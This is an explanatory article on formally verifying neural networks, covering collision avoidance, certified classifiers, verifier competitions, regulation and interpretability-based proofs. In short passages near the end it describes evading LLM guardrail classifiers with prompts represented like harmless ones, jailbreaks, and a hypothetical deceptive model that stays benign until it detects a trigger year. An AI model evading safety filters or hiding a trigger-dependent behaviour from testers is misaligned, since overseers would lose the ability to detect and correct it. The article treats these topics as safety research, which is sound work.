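In closed-loop verification, researchers check a controller together with the system it controls. Here, the network's advice changes the aircraft's motion, which changes the network's next input. The requirement then concerns the flight, for example that the two aircraft never come too close, so a proof does not need a table of correct advisories.

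A verifier begins with the set of all possible starting situations. It calculates bounds on the network's scores across the set and checks whether one advisory is best throughout. If so, it applies the equations of motion to the set, which gives the possible situations one second later, and repeats the process. If none of these sets overlaps with the forbidden region, no starting situation can lead there. The exact sets have complicated shapes, so verifiers replace them with simpler, slightly larger ones, and the excess can build up with every step. An overlap therefore doesn't prove that there is a failure, so verifiers also run simulations to look for a real one.

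*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results from an annual competition for such programs. One of the competition's 12 problems, VerticalCAS, uses nine small networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. An aircraft is descending towards the altitude of an intruder, which starts 129 to 133 feet below it. Once a second for ten seconds, one of the networks issues an advisory and the pilot accelerates accordingly. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet.

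The problem allows the pilot a choice of accelerations for most advisories, but the programs reduced this to two kinds of pilot, one who always picks the middle value and one who always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together. Two programs, CORA and CROWN-Reach, covered both pilots and gave the same result in every case.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
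|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation |
| 25.5 | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 | Violation | Violation |

Every result took less than 0.4 seconds. A third program, JuliaReach, considered only the first pilot and got the same results.

No network could have prevented the violations in the last two rows. Suppose the intruder is 129 feet below, the aircraft is descending at 25.5 feet per second, and the pilot immediately pulls up with the strongest acceleration allowed, a third of gravity. The gap is 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 feet after two. With an initial descent of 28.5 feet per second, the gap falls below 100 feet from every starting height. A violation of this requirement is also not a near-collision, because the aircraft are still 23 seconds from losing horizontal separation at that point. The 22.5 row is more informative because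 it shows that the same advice can be enough for one pilot but not for another.

The proofs are just as narrow, since each applies to a four-foot range of heights, one rate of descent, one starting time and one fixed way of responding. They cover every height within that range, which no number of simulations could, but proving the system safe for all encounters would take a very large number of such proofs and a more realistic model of the pilot.

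Another problem in the competition suggests that adversarial training can make a controller easier to verify, although the training does not itself prove the controller safe. A simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using one of two controllers of the same size. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained on whole sets of slightly different inputs instead of single points, which is a form of adversarial training. The verifier CORA proved the adversarially trained controller safe in 2.3 seconds and needed 412 seconds for the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach took 22 and 135 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the adversarially trained controller.

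Small changes in how a system is modelled can reverse the result of a verification. In one problem, a controller balances a pendulum and updates its output at fixed intervals. Three programs modelled the controller this way and proved that it met the requirement. The fourth, immrax, found a violation because it modelled the controller as reacting continuously. A proof applies to the model of the system, so engineers still have to show that the model matches the equipment.

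In 2026 the programs settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, though JuliaReach solved several of them much faster. A spacecraft-docking problem remained unsolved. No network in the competition had more than a thousand units or more than 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation, but repeated interaction with a moving system makes the sets harder to control.

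### What regulators ask for

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, whose Issue 02 appeared in 2024. One objective is that developers provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". These limit the difference between a model's error rate on its training data, E_in, and its error rate in use, E_out. Because the training data are a random sample, the bound comes with a probability:

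$$P\bigl(|E_{out}-E_{in}|<\varepsilon\bigr)>1-\delta$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference and δ is the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong. Statistical learning theory offers a formula for ε. With N training examples and a number d that measures how complicated the family of models is, it gives:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

If d is 10,000 and δ is 5%, then with a million examples the error rate in use could exceed the training error by up to 23 percentage points, a margin too wide to be useful for a safety system. With 100 million examples, the margin would still be about 3 points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests that developers can get tighter ones from a large separate set of test data. Like the failure rates for automated cars, those tighter bounds still describe an average over the expected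 inputs.

EASA also wants evidence from across the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Developers should show that a model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise, in both normal situations and unusual ones at the edges of the domain. For robustness, they should test it in adverse conditions, on inputs unlike its training data and on "adversarial" test cases. EASA suggests using optimisation to find such cases and then retraining the model on them, which is adversarial training. It considers formal methods promising but currently limited to local evaluations.

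Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net satisfies these objectives more directly. Because the system agrees with the table at every grid point, they conclude that the generalisation gap is certain to be exactly zero. This is correct for the grid, but a regulator would still have to accept that the grid is fine enough and that rounding to the nearest point is safe. The researchers' simplified systems have not gone through certification.

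EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12 on a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where a human user may be remote or absent. According to Christensen and colleagues, it also splits the objective on generalisation into a bound that developers estimate in advance and one that they verify afterwards. They think that a Safety Net meets the verification part by design, but that estimating a bound in advance remains difficult for any large network.

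Binding rules are at an earlier stage. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported in November 2025 that EASA had opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for three months of comments. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the proposal gives the industry technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

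Article 15 of that Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to cause a mistake. The article does not specify a perturbation set or an acceptable attack success rate, and it does not require proof. EASA's objectives, by contrast, are mostly about how a system behaves across the conditions in which it is meant to work, and include adversarial cases as one kind of test.

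A system could do well on one set of requirements and badly on the other. If someone broadcast the position of an aircraft that did not exist, a Safety Net would return the table's advisory for it. The advisory would be correct for the input, but the pilot would turn to avoid a nonexistent aircraft, possibly towards a real one. Preventing this requires checks on the incoming signals.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2027, to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. Neither timetable covers certified aircraft systems, because the Act leaves civil aviation to its own legislation. Future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account,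 so Article 15 will affect collision avoidance systems only through those rules.

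## Certified classifiers: proofs about a neighbourhood of inputs

Image classifiers have no table of correct outputs like the one for collision avoidance, so proofs about them usually cover one labelled test picture at a time. The specification requires the classifier to give the correct label to that picture and every near-copy in the perturbation set.

### Bounding a small network by hand

A network with two inputs is enough to show how such a proof works. Each input lies between −1 and 1, and the output is:

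$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the collision avoidance networks. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same two units as the first layer of a longer example. Suppose y must never exceed 2.5.

The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but loose, because the method treats the two sums as independent. For y to reach 4, both sums would have to equal 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once.

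A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For a sum z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. Putting this line in place of each ReLU gives:

$$y\le\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1=x_1+2\le 3$$

The x₂ terms now cancel, as they should, and the bound falls to 3. The remaining error comes from using a straight line where the function has a bend.

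Both calculations are forms of bound propagation, which passes bounds through a network layer by layer. It is fast, but looseness in one layer carries over into the next, so the final bound for a deep network can be far above the true maximum. Neither bound here proves that y stays below 2.5, so a verifier that used only bound propagation would return "unknown".

Branch and bound removes the bends by splitting the problem into cases. If the first unit is off, y is just the second unit's output, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further splitting. If the first unit is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the relaxation of the second unit still gives a bound of 3, so this case must be split on the second unit. With both units on, y equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. With only the first on, y equals x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. These three cases prove the property. They also show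 that the maximum is exactly 2, since y equals 2 when x₁ is 1.

Small perturbation sets are easier to verify because fewer units can switch between on and off within them, which leaves fewer cases to split.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues' proof that exact verification is NP-complete relates it to a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is made of brackets with three terms each, such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. Every known method takes exponential time on the hardest such formulas.

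Any such formula can be turned into a question about a neural network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems built on this idea. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. The bracket "A or B or not C" can become a single unit:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(C-A-B)$$

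If every input is 0 or 1, this unit gives 1 when A and B are false and C is true, which is the only combination that makes the bracket false. Otherwise it gives 0. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all these units, so it reaches 1 only if every bracket is true.

Inputs such as 0.5 have no logical meaning, so a second output has to rule them out. Two more units per variable can calculate ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these values up.

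Proving that no input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0 is the same as proving that no assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any given logical formula can be satisfied. This is a worst-case result, though, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

### What verifiers can settle

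Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a verifier can answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 sets of questions and the extended track had nine. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

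α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when 11 teams entered 13 programs. The regular track had grown to 24 sets with 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five of the sets.

| Networks | Weights per network | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
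| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The first row shows how fast verification has improved. It covers the networks and properties on which Reluplex spent about ten days in 2017, leaving five cases unsettled. In 2026 three programs settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question, or at most six hours in total. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

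The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the image generators had 68 million weights, but only five of their inputs could vary, so a verifier could cut the input region into small pieces. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, and some questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. By contrast, two transformer classifiers for CIFAR-10 had at most 76,000 weights, and their designers had made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them.

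The share of questions settled also depends on how the organisers chose the questions. The team that supplied the CIFAR-100 questions left out pictures that a simple method could verify, so α,β-CROWN would settle a larger share of an ordinary sample.

One entry, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic program that runs projected gradient descent and then bound propagation, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Its totals are lower partly because they cover only 17 sets. Even so, the comparison suggests that an ordinary attack finds most of the failures that verifiers can find, and that verifiers use their extra computation mainly to prove that no failures exist.

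The program in second place, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

### Wrong proofs and hidden counterexamples

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and verifiers are complicated programs that can have bugs.

Ladner and colleagues report that the winning program produced one incorrect result in 2026, NeuralSAT produced 94 and a new program called Agate produced 955. Five programs, including Vibecheck, produced none. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that processed them.

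Another entry, SobolBox, is unsound by design. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if nothing it finds violates it. The highest output it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, but SobolBox treats it as an upper bound. On the image generation questions, the organisers penalised it for two wrong answers but credited it with nine proofs, one more than either leading program. When no other program can settle a question, the organisers cannot tell whether a claimed proof is correct.

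This problem arose in the 2023 competition, when the program Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of transformers and no entrant had found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* that these results were later found to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

They therefore built questions whose answers they already knew. For a randomly generated input, they chose a point within the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it. They also used adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the set correctly, so that an attack would not find the planted point. At that point, they kept the wrong label's score only slightly above the correct label's, because a larger gap made the point easier to find. A verifier that reports a proof that the network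 classifies the whole set correctly must have a bug.

The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues used adversarial training to produce networks that withstand a standard attack but still fail at a known point within the set of input changes used in training. They did this on purpose with artificial data, so the benchmark shows that adversarial training can leave such points behind, but not how often it ordinarily does.

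Rounding also causes problems. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one program could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 competition required a counterexample to meet the specification exactly before it could overrule a proof. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

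### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate without analysing the network. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy. No change to the picture can then alter the vote if its total size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, is below:

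$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 99% it gives 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between two labels. No other shape of boundary lets a smaller change overturn the vote. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side of a flat boundary, the original picture must be 2.33 standard deviations away from it. Moving the picture that far towards the boundary splits the vote evenly.

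A radius of 1.16 allows an attacker to turn one colour value from black to full brightness, but it is tiny when the change covers the whole picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they all change by the same amount, each can change by only

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.003$$

This is about three-quarters of one brightness level out of 255. To cover changes of 8 levels in every pixel at the same p, σ would have to be about 5.2, more than five times the full range from black to white, and the noise would hide the picture.

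The certificate is also statistical, because p is estimated from a sample. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99%, so the radius could be too high for up to one picture in twenty. Greater confidence and a larger radius both require more copies. At the same confidence, 300,000 copies with the same label would raise the radius only from 1.16 to 2.13.

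In return, smoothing works with any classifier, however large, and needs only its outputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) identifies the computation needed for every prediction as one of the main obstacles to using smoothing.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Smoothing works by averaging away sudden changes in a classifier's output. A Lipschitz network has a limit on such changes built into its weights. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs,

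$$\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

For a classifier, F gives one score per label, and the predicted label is the one with the highest score. If the highest score exceeds the next by M, no change to the input smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the label. The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling.

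Every network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but usually nobody knows a useful value for it. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a correct upper limit, but often one that is far too large. If each of ten layers can at most triple a distance, the limit for the network is 3^10, or 59,049.

Brau and colleagues show why a large margin does not guarantee robustness when L is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of size 0.07 reduced it to zero. On the same image, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, although its margin was only about 0.34 by the formula.

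Designers can get a Lipschitz constant of 1 by building each layer from a rotation, which moves points without changing the distances between them. Some penalise departures from a rotation in the training loss, but this only brings the constant close to 1. Others calculate the weights with a formula that always produces a rotation, or use a training algorithm that keeps each layer a rotation at every step. Training must also push the correct class's score well above the others, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero.

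Extra training data helps here, as it does in adversarial training. Generated pictures have added up to 8 percentage points to certified accuracy, and one study cited by Brau and colleagues found that each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input together, so its output can change arbitrarily fast when the input values are large. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

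Software bugs can also undermine these certificates. A common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, it divides by too small a number and overstates the radius. Tobler and colleagues formally verified a program that issues such certificates and found exploitable errors in an earlier one. In one demonstration, the faulty program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though attacks succeeded within the certified distance.

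A certificate of this kind shows that a label is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently mistakes a horse for a dog can have a valid certificate that it will make the same mistake on every near-copy of the picture. Researchers can check both stability and correctness on a labelled test picture, but nobody has the correct label when the classifier is in use.

### Certified accuracy and attack-tested accuracy

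Certified training puts upper bounds in the loss, as De Palma's method does. The networks in the next table learned from a mixture of two losses, one on adversarial examples and one from interval bounds like those in the worked example. The adversarial loss helps preserve accuracy, and the interval loss keeps the bounds tight enough for a proof. Ladner and colleagues report results for all 10,000 test pictures per network, and they gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

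| Dataset and change per value | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

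The network with the best attack-tested result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and withstands AutoAttack on 75.28% of images. The certified figure in the table, 35.49%, is about 40 percentage points lower. The true gap may be smaller, because 75.28% is an upper bound on the first network's robust accuracy and 35.49% is a lower bound on the certified network's.

The attack-tested network is probably more robust in practice than the certified one, because Mądry and colleagues' method held up well under AutoAttack. The certified network mislabels 43% of unaltered pictures, which would rule it out for most purposes. Certification looks more practical at 2/255, where two-thirds of the pictures have a proof and accuracy on unaltered pictures is above 83%.

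The undecided pictures also matter more at 2/255. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be more robust than the standard one even though fewer of its pictures have proofs. Across the six networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 pictures, which took about 35 days of computing. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification mainly for safety-critical and security-critical systems because it takes so much computation.

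### Guardrail classifiers for language models

Companies often place a smaller model, called a guardrail classifier, in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. Proving that the classifier catches them all would require a precise definition of the set of harmful prompts, which nobody has. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by defining the set inside the model.

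Kezins and colleagues studied guardrail classifiers that turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, called its activation vector. The last layer converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier, recorded the vectors and drew a box around them, rotated to fit the data closely. They then asked whether every point in the box would score above the threshold.

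This question is easy to answer exactly. With weights wᵢ, a constant b and a box that runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in each direction, the lowest possible sum is:

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i)+b$$

This is an interval bound. The interval bound in the worked example was loose because both inputs appeared in two units. Here each number appears once in a single sum, so the bound is exact.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box contained points that scored too low, and so did every set of smaller boxes drawn around clusters of vectors. The researchers conclude that none of the classifiers has a deterministic safety guarantee.

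The conclusion is right, but an ordinary test would have shown it. Some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, and any box that contains the vector of a missed prompt must fail the check.

The more basic difficulty is that most points in a box of activation vectors do not correspond to any prompt, because the box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many prompts of any given length. Nobody can work backwards from a low-scoring point to a text, because the vector is a compressed summary of the whole prompt. A counterexample in the box may therefore be one that no user could cause.

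A successful proof would also cover too few harmful prompts. When Kezins and colleagues checked 100 new toxic prompts, the single box for the Llama classifier contained the vectors of only 23. An attacker would look for a harmful prompt that the model represents much like a harmless one, and its vector would probably lie outside the box. The proof concerns only the last layer, and this attack targets earlier layers.

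The researchers also fitted bell curves to the vectors and calculated what share of the fitted distribution scored above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On 100 real toxic prompts, the classifiers caught 85, 100 and 86 respectively. The mismatch suggests that the curves describe the real vectors poorly. If so, the percentages don't reliably estimate how many harmful prompts each classifier would catch.

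Other researchers have certified text classifiers on sets of actual texts. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate that covers every text that can be made from the original text with up to a given number of edits, such as inserting or replacing a character. The set is well defined, but a complete rewording of a harmful request would fall outside it.

### Power grids: proofs over the whole input domain

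Power grid operators regularly have to find the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading equipment. The exact calculation is slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues verified such networks for grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Their proofs cover every combination of demands in each network's stated input domain, not just small changes around known examples.

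Such proofs are possible because the inputs and the requirements can both be specified clearly. The inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, so the domain is easy to write down and every point in it is a possible state of demand. The requirements are limits on voltages, currents and generator output, which engineers already have as formulas.

How easily a neural network can be verified also depends on what it predicts. One version predicts generator settings and relies on a separate program to work out the state of the rest of the grid. That program repeats its calculation until the answer settles, so a verifier cannot carry bounds through it. A second version predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give the currents and power flows. To check the line between two buses, a verifier needs only the four outputs that describe their voltages.

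Giraud and colleagues also used bound propagation during training. Ordinary training penalises violations on the training examples, while theirs also penalises an upper bound on the worst violation anywhere in the domain. This greatly reduced the worst-case violations without making the predictions noticeably less accurate.

Verifying a limit here means proving a bound on how far the network could exceed it. If the bound is zero, the limit holds throughout the domain. Otherwise, operators know the greatest possible overload and can leave a safety margin. The voltage-predicting network can also make small errors in balancing supply and demand. A generator at the affected bus can make up the difference, but at a bus with only consumers, some of them might have to be cut off.

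## A small transformer explained and proved: what understanding adds

Most verifiers use a network's architecture and weights, but not the method the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find that method by reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm that people can follow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether knowing the algorithm makes proofs shorter. It uses tiny versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and proves how accurate each one is over its whole input space.

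### The largest of four numbers

Each network receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run a network on all of them and compare every proof with the true accuracy.

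The networks have a single attention step, which gives each input number a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. The researchers found that the weight depends almost entirely on the number's size, with each increase of 1 multiplying the weight by about 3.4. The network then copies the mixture to its output, where each number raises its own score about 22 points more than it raises the others. A separate path runs directly from the last number to the output, but it typically shifts scores by only about 2.5 points. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of attention that depends on position, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

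Suppose the input is 12, 40, 7, 39. On these average figures, 40 gets 77% of the weight, 39 gets 23% and the other two get almost nothing. The score for 40 is about 12 points ahead, so the network correctly answers 40.

An input like 39, 39, 40, 39 is much harder. The three copies of 39 together get 47% of the weight, which cuts the lead of 40 to about 1.5 points, and the separate path could overturn that lead. Only 252 of the 16.8 million inputs contain three copies of one number and one copy of the next number up, so a test of 1,000 random inputs would have only a 1.5% chance of including one. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such small numbers.

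### From mechanism to proof

The theorem that Gross and colleagues wanted has a simple form. For a network M, they looked for the highest number b for which they could prove:

$$\frac{1}{64^4}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\bigl[M(t)=\max(t)\bigr]\ \ge\ b$$

The sum counts the inputs t on which the network is right. To get b, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a number from a network's weights, and proved that for any network with this architecture, the number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. They wrote 102 such programs, or proof strategies, and ran them on all 151 networks.

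The simplest strategy is brute force, which runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it takes far more computation than any other strategy.

A second strategy relies on attention producing a mixture. The input 12, 40, 7, 39 lies "between" inputs such as 12, 40, 12, 39 and 7, 40, 7, 39, which have the same largest number and the same last number. If the network is right on all inputs of this simpler kind, it must be right on the mixed one. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It saves more work by assuming the least favourable order each time, but as a result it counts some correct answers as wrong.

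The other 100 strategies rely on the rest of the mechanism. For example, numbers far below the largest get almost no weight, so a program can replace them all with a single worst case. The table shows a few results, averaged over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Growth with the range of numbers | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
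| Brute force | 140 trillion | Fifth power | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | Cube | 95.3% |
| Further use of the mechanism | 2 million | Square | 70.2% |
| The same, with attention simplified to "larger number, more weight" | 4 million | Square | 67.5% |

Brute force is the best choice for a network this small. The shorter proofs matter for larger vocabularies, where the work of brute force grows much faster. With 100,000 tokens instead of 64 numbers, four positions would allow 10^20 inputs, which is too many to run, but only 10^10 pairs of tokens, which a computer could manage.

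The proofs also measure how good an explanation is. A proof assumes the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a low bound. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was higher for networks whose attention more closely followed the simple rule. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test any explanation of this kind, whatever method produced it.

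### Small errors that compound

The networks get 99.92% of inputs right, but the third strategy proves only that they get at least 70.2% right. Most of the difference comes from assuming the worst about several parts of the calculation separately, even when they depend on the same input number. The same shortcut made the first bound on the two-input network in the previous section too loose. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving most of the shared dependence into one of the two parts. Without that step, the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

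Even a part that hardly affects the network's answers can ruin a proof. The researchers simplified the separate path from the last number to the output, then bounded what the simplification left out. The average bound was 63.3% when they did this carefully, but 0.0003% when they used a cruder bound.

Gross and colleagues consider compounding errors the main obstacle to larger proofs. The attention weights come from multiplying several tables of numbers. Simplifying the final product causes only a small error. But a proof that simplifies each table first has to allow for the resulting errors combining in the most damaging way, and this allowance is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In the real network, the errors mostly cancel out, as the effects of random changes to an image do. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel, and without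 one a proof cannot assume that they do.

A deep network has many more places for such errors to build up. The networks in the study had one layer and lacked the MLP blocks that hold most of a typical language model's weights. The researchers repeated their tests on 604 more networks with inputs of various lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. But researchers studying large language models have settled for much less than a proof over all inputs.

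### Measures and understanding

Adversarial training is an engineering measure justified by its results on the inputs people have tried. If a developer trained one of these small networks on its mistakes and then saw no errors in 1,000 random tests, they could not tell from that result which inputs were most likely to fail.

Someone who understands a system can predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried, and where those predictions stop being reliable. The account of the small network lets us predict that reordering the numbers will almost never change the answer, and identify 39, 39, 40, 39 as a doubtful case before running it. We can also predict that the same attention rule would fail on inputs of five numbers, because four copies of 39 would together get about 1.16 times as much weight as a single 40.

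A proof is possible without understanding, as in brute force and the Safety Net for collision avoidance. A proof requires understanding only when there are too many inputs to check and general verifiers are too slow.

People disagree about how much safety depends on understanding. Before anyone could calculate the stresses in an arch, masons built stone bridges that stood for centuries. They made the bridges thicker than seemed necessary and repaired the cracks. Much of modern engineering still relies on margins, several layers of protection and learning from accidents. Nanda (2025), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of AI in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. Nanda doubts that any current method will give highly reliable safeguards for AI far more capable than people, and therefore argues that developers should combine many imperfect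 defences, so that an AI with bad aims is likely to get caught even though nobody can guarantee it.

The opposing argument is that margins work only while conditions stay roughly as the engineers expected. Unlike traffic on a bridge, an attacker searches for the weakest point. Layers of defence have the same problem. If three filters each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a million gets past them all. If they all miss the same attacks, one in a hundred gets through. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers can currently find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, only by trial and error, and that looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

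A new environment can use up a margin even without an attacker. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and so would pass every test run before then.

Both arguments are right about some systems. Margins and repair work fairly well for robotaxis, because crashes mostly happen one at a time and a company can investigate each one and update its software. They work badly for an agent that anyone, including an attacker, can send 10,000 emails. But the threat of an attacker doesn't by itself show that developers need to understand the model, since CaMeL limits the harm from prompt injections without anyone understanding the language models inside it.

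### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a general framework for guarantees of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guaranteed safe system would have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

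The verified collision avoidance problems are a small version of this setup. The equations of motion are the world model, the 100-foot gap is the specification, and a program such as CORA is the verifier.

A proof is attractive because it covers every situation in the world model, including those an attacker would choose and those that have never come up. Other people can audit the proof without trusting the AI or its developer. The framework allows the AI to be a black box, although work on compact proofs suggests that understanding a network could make verification much easier.

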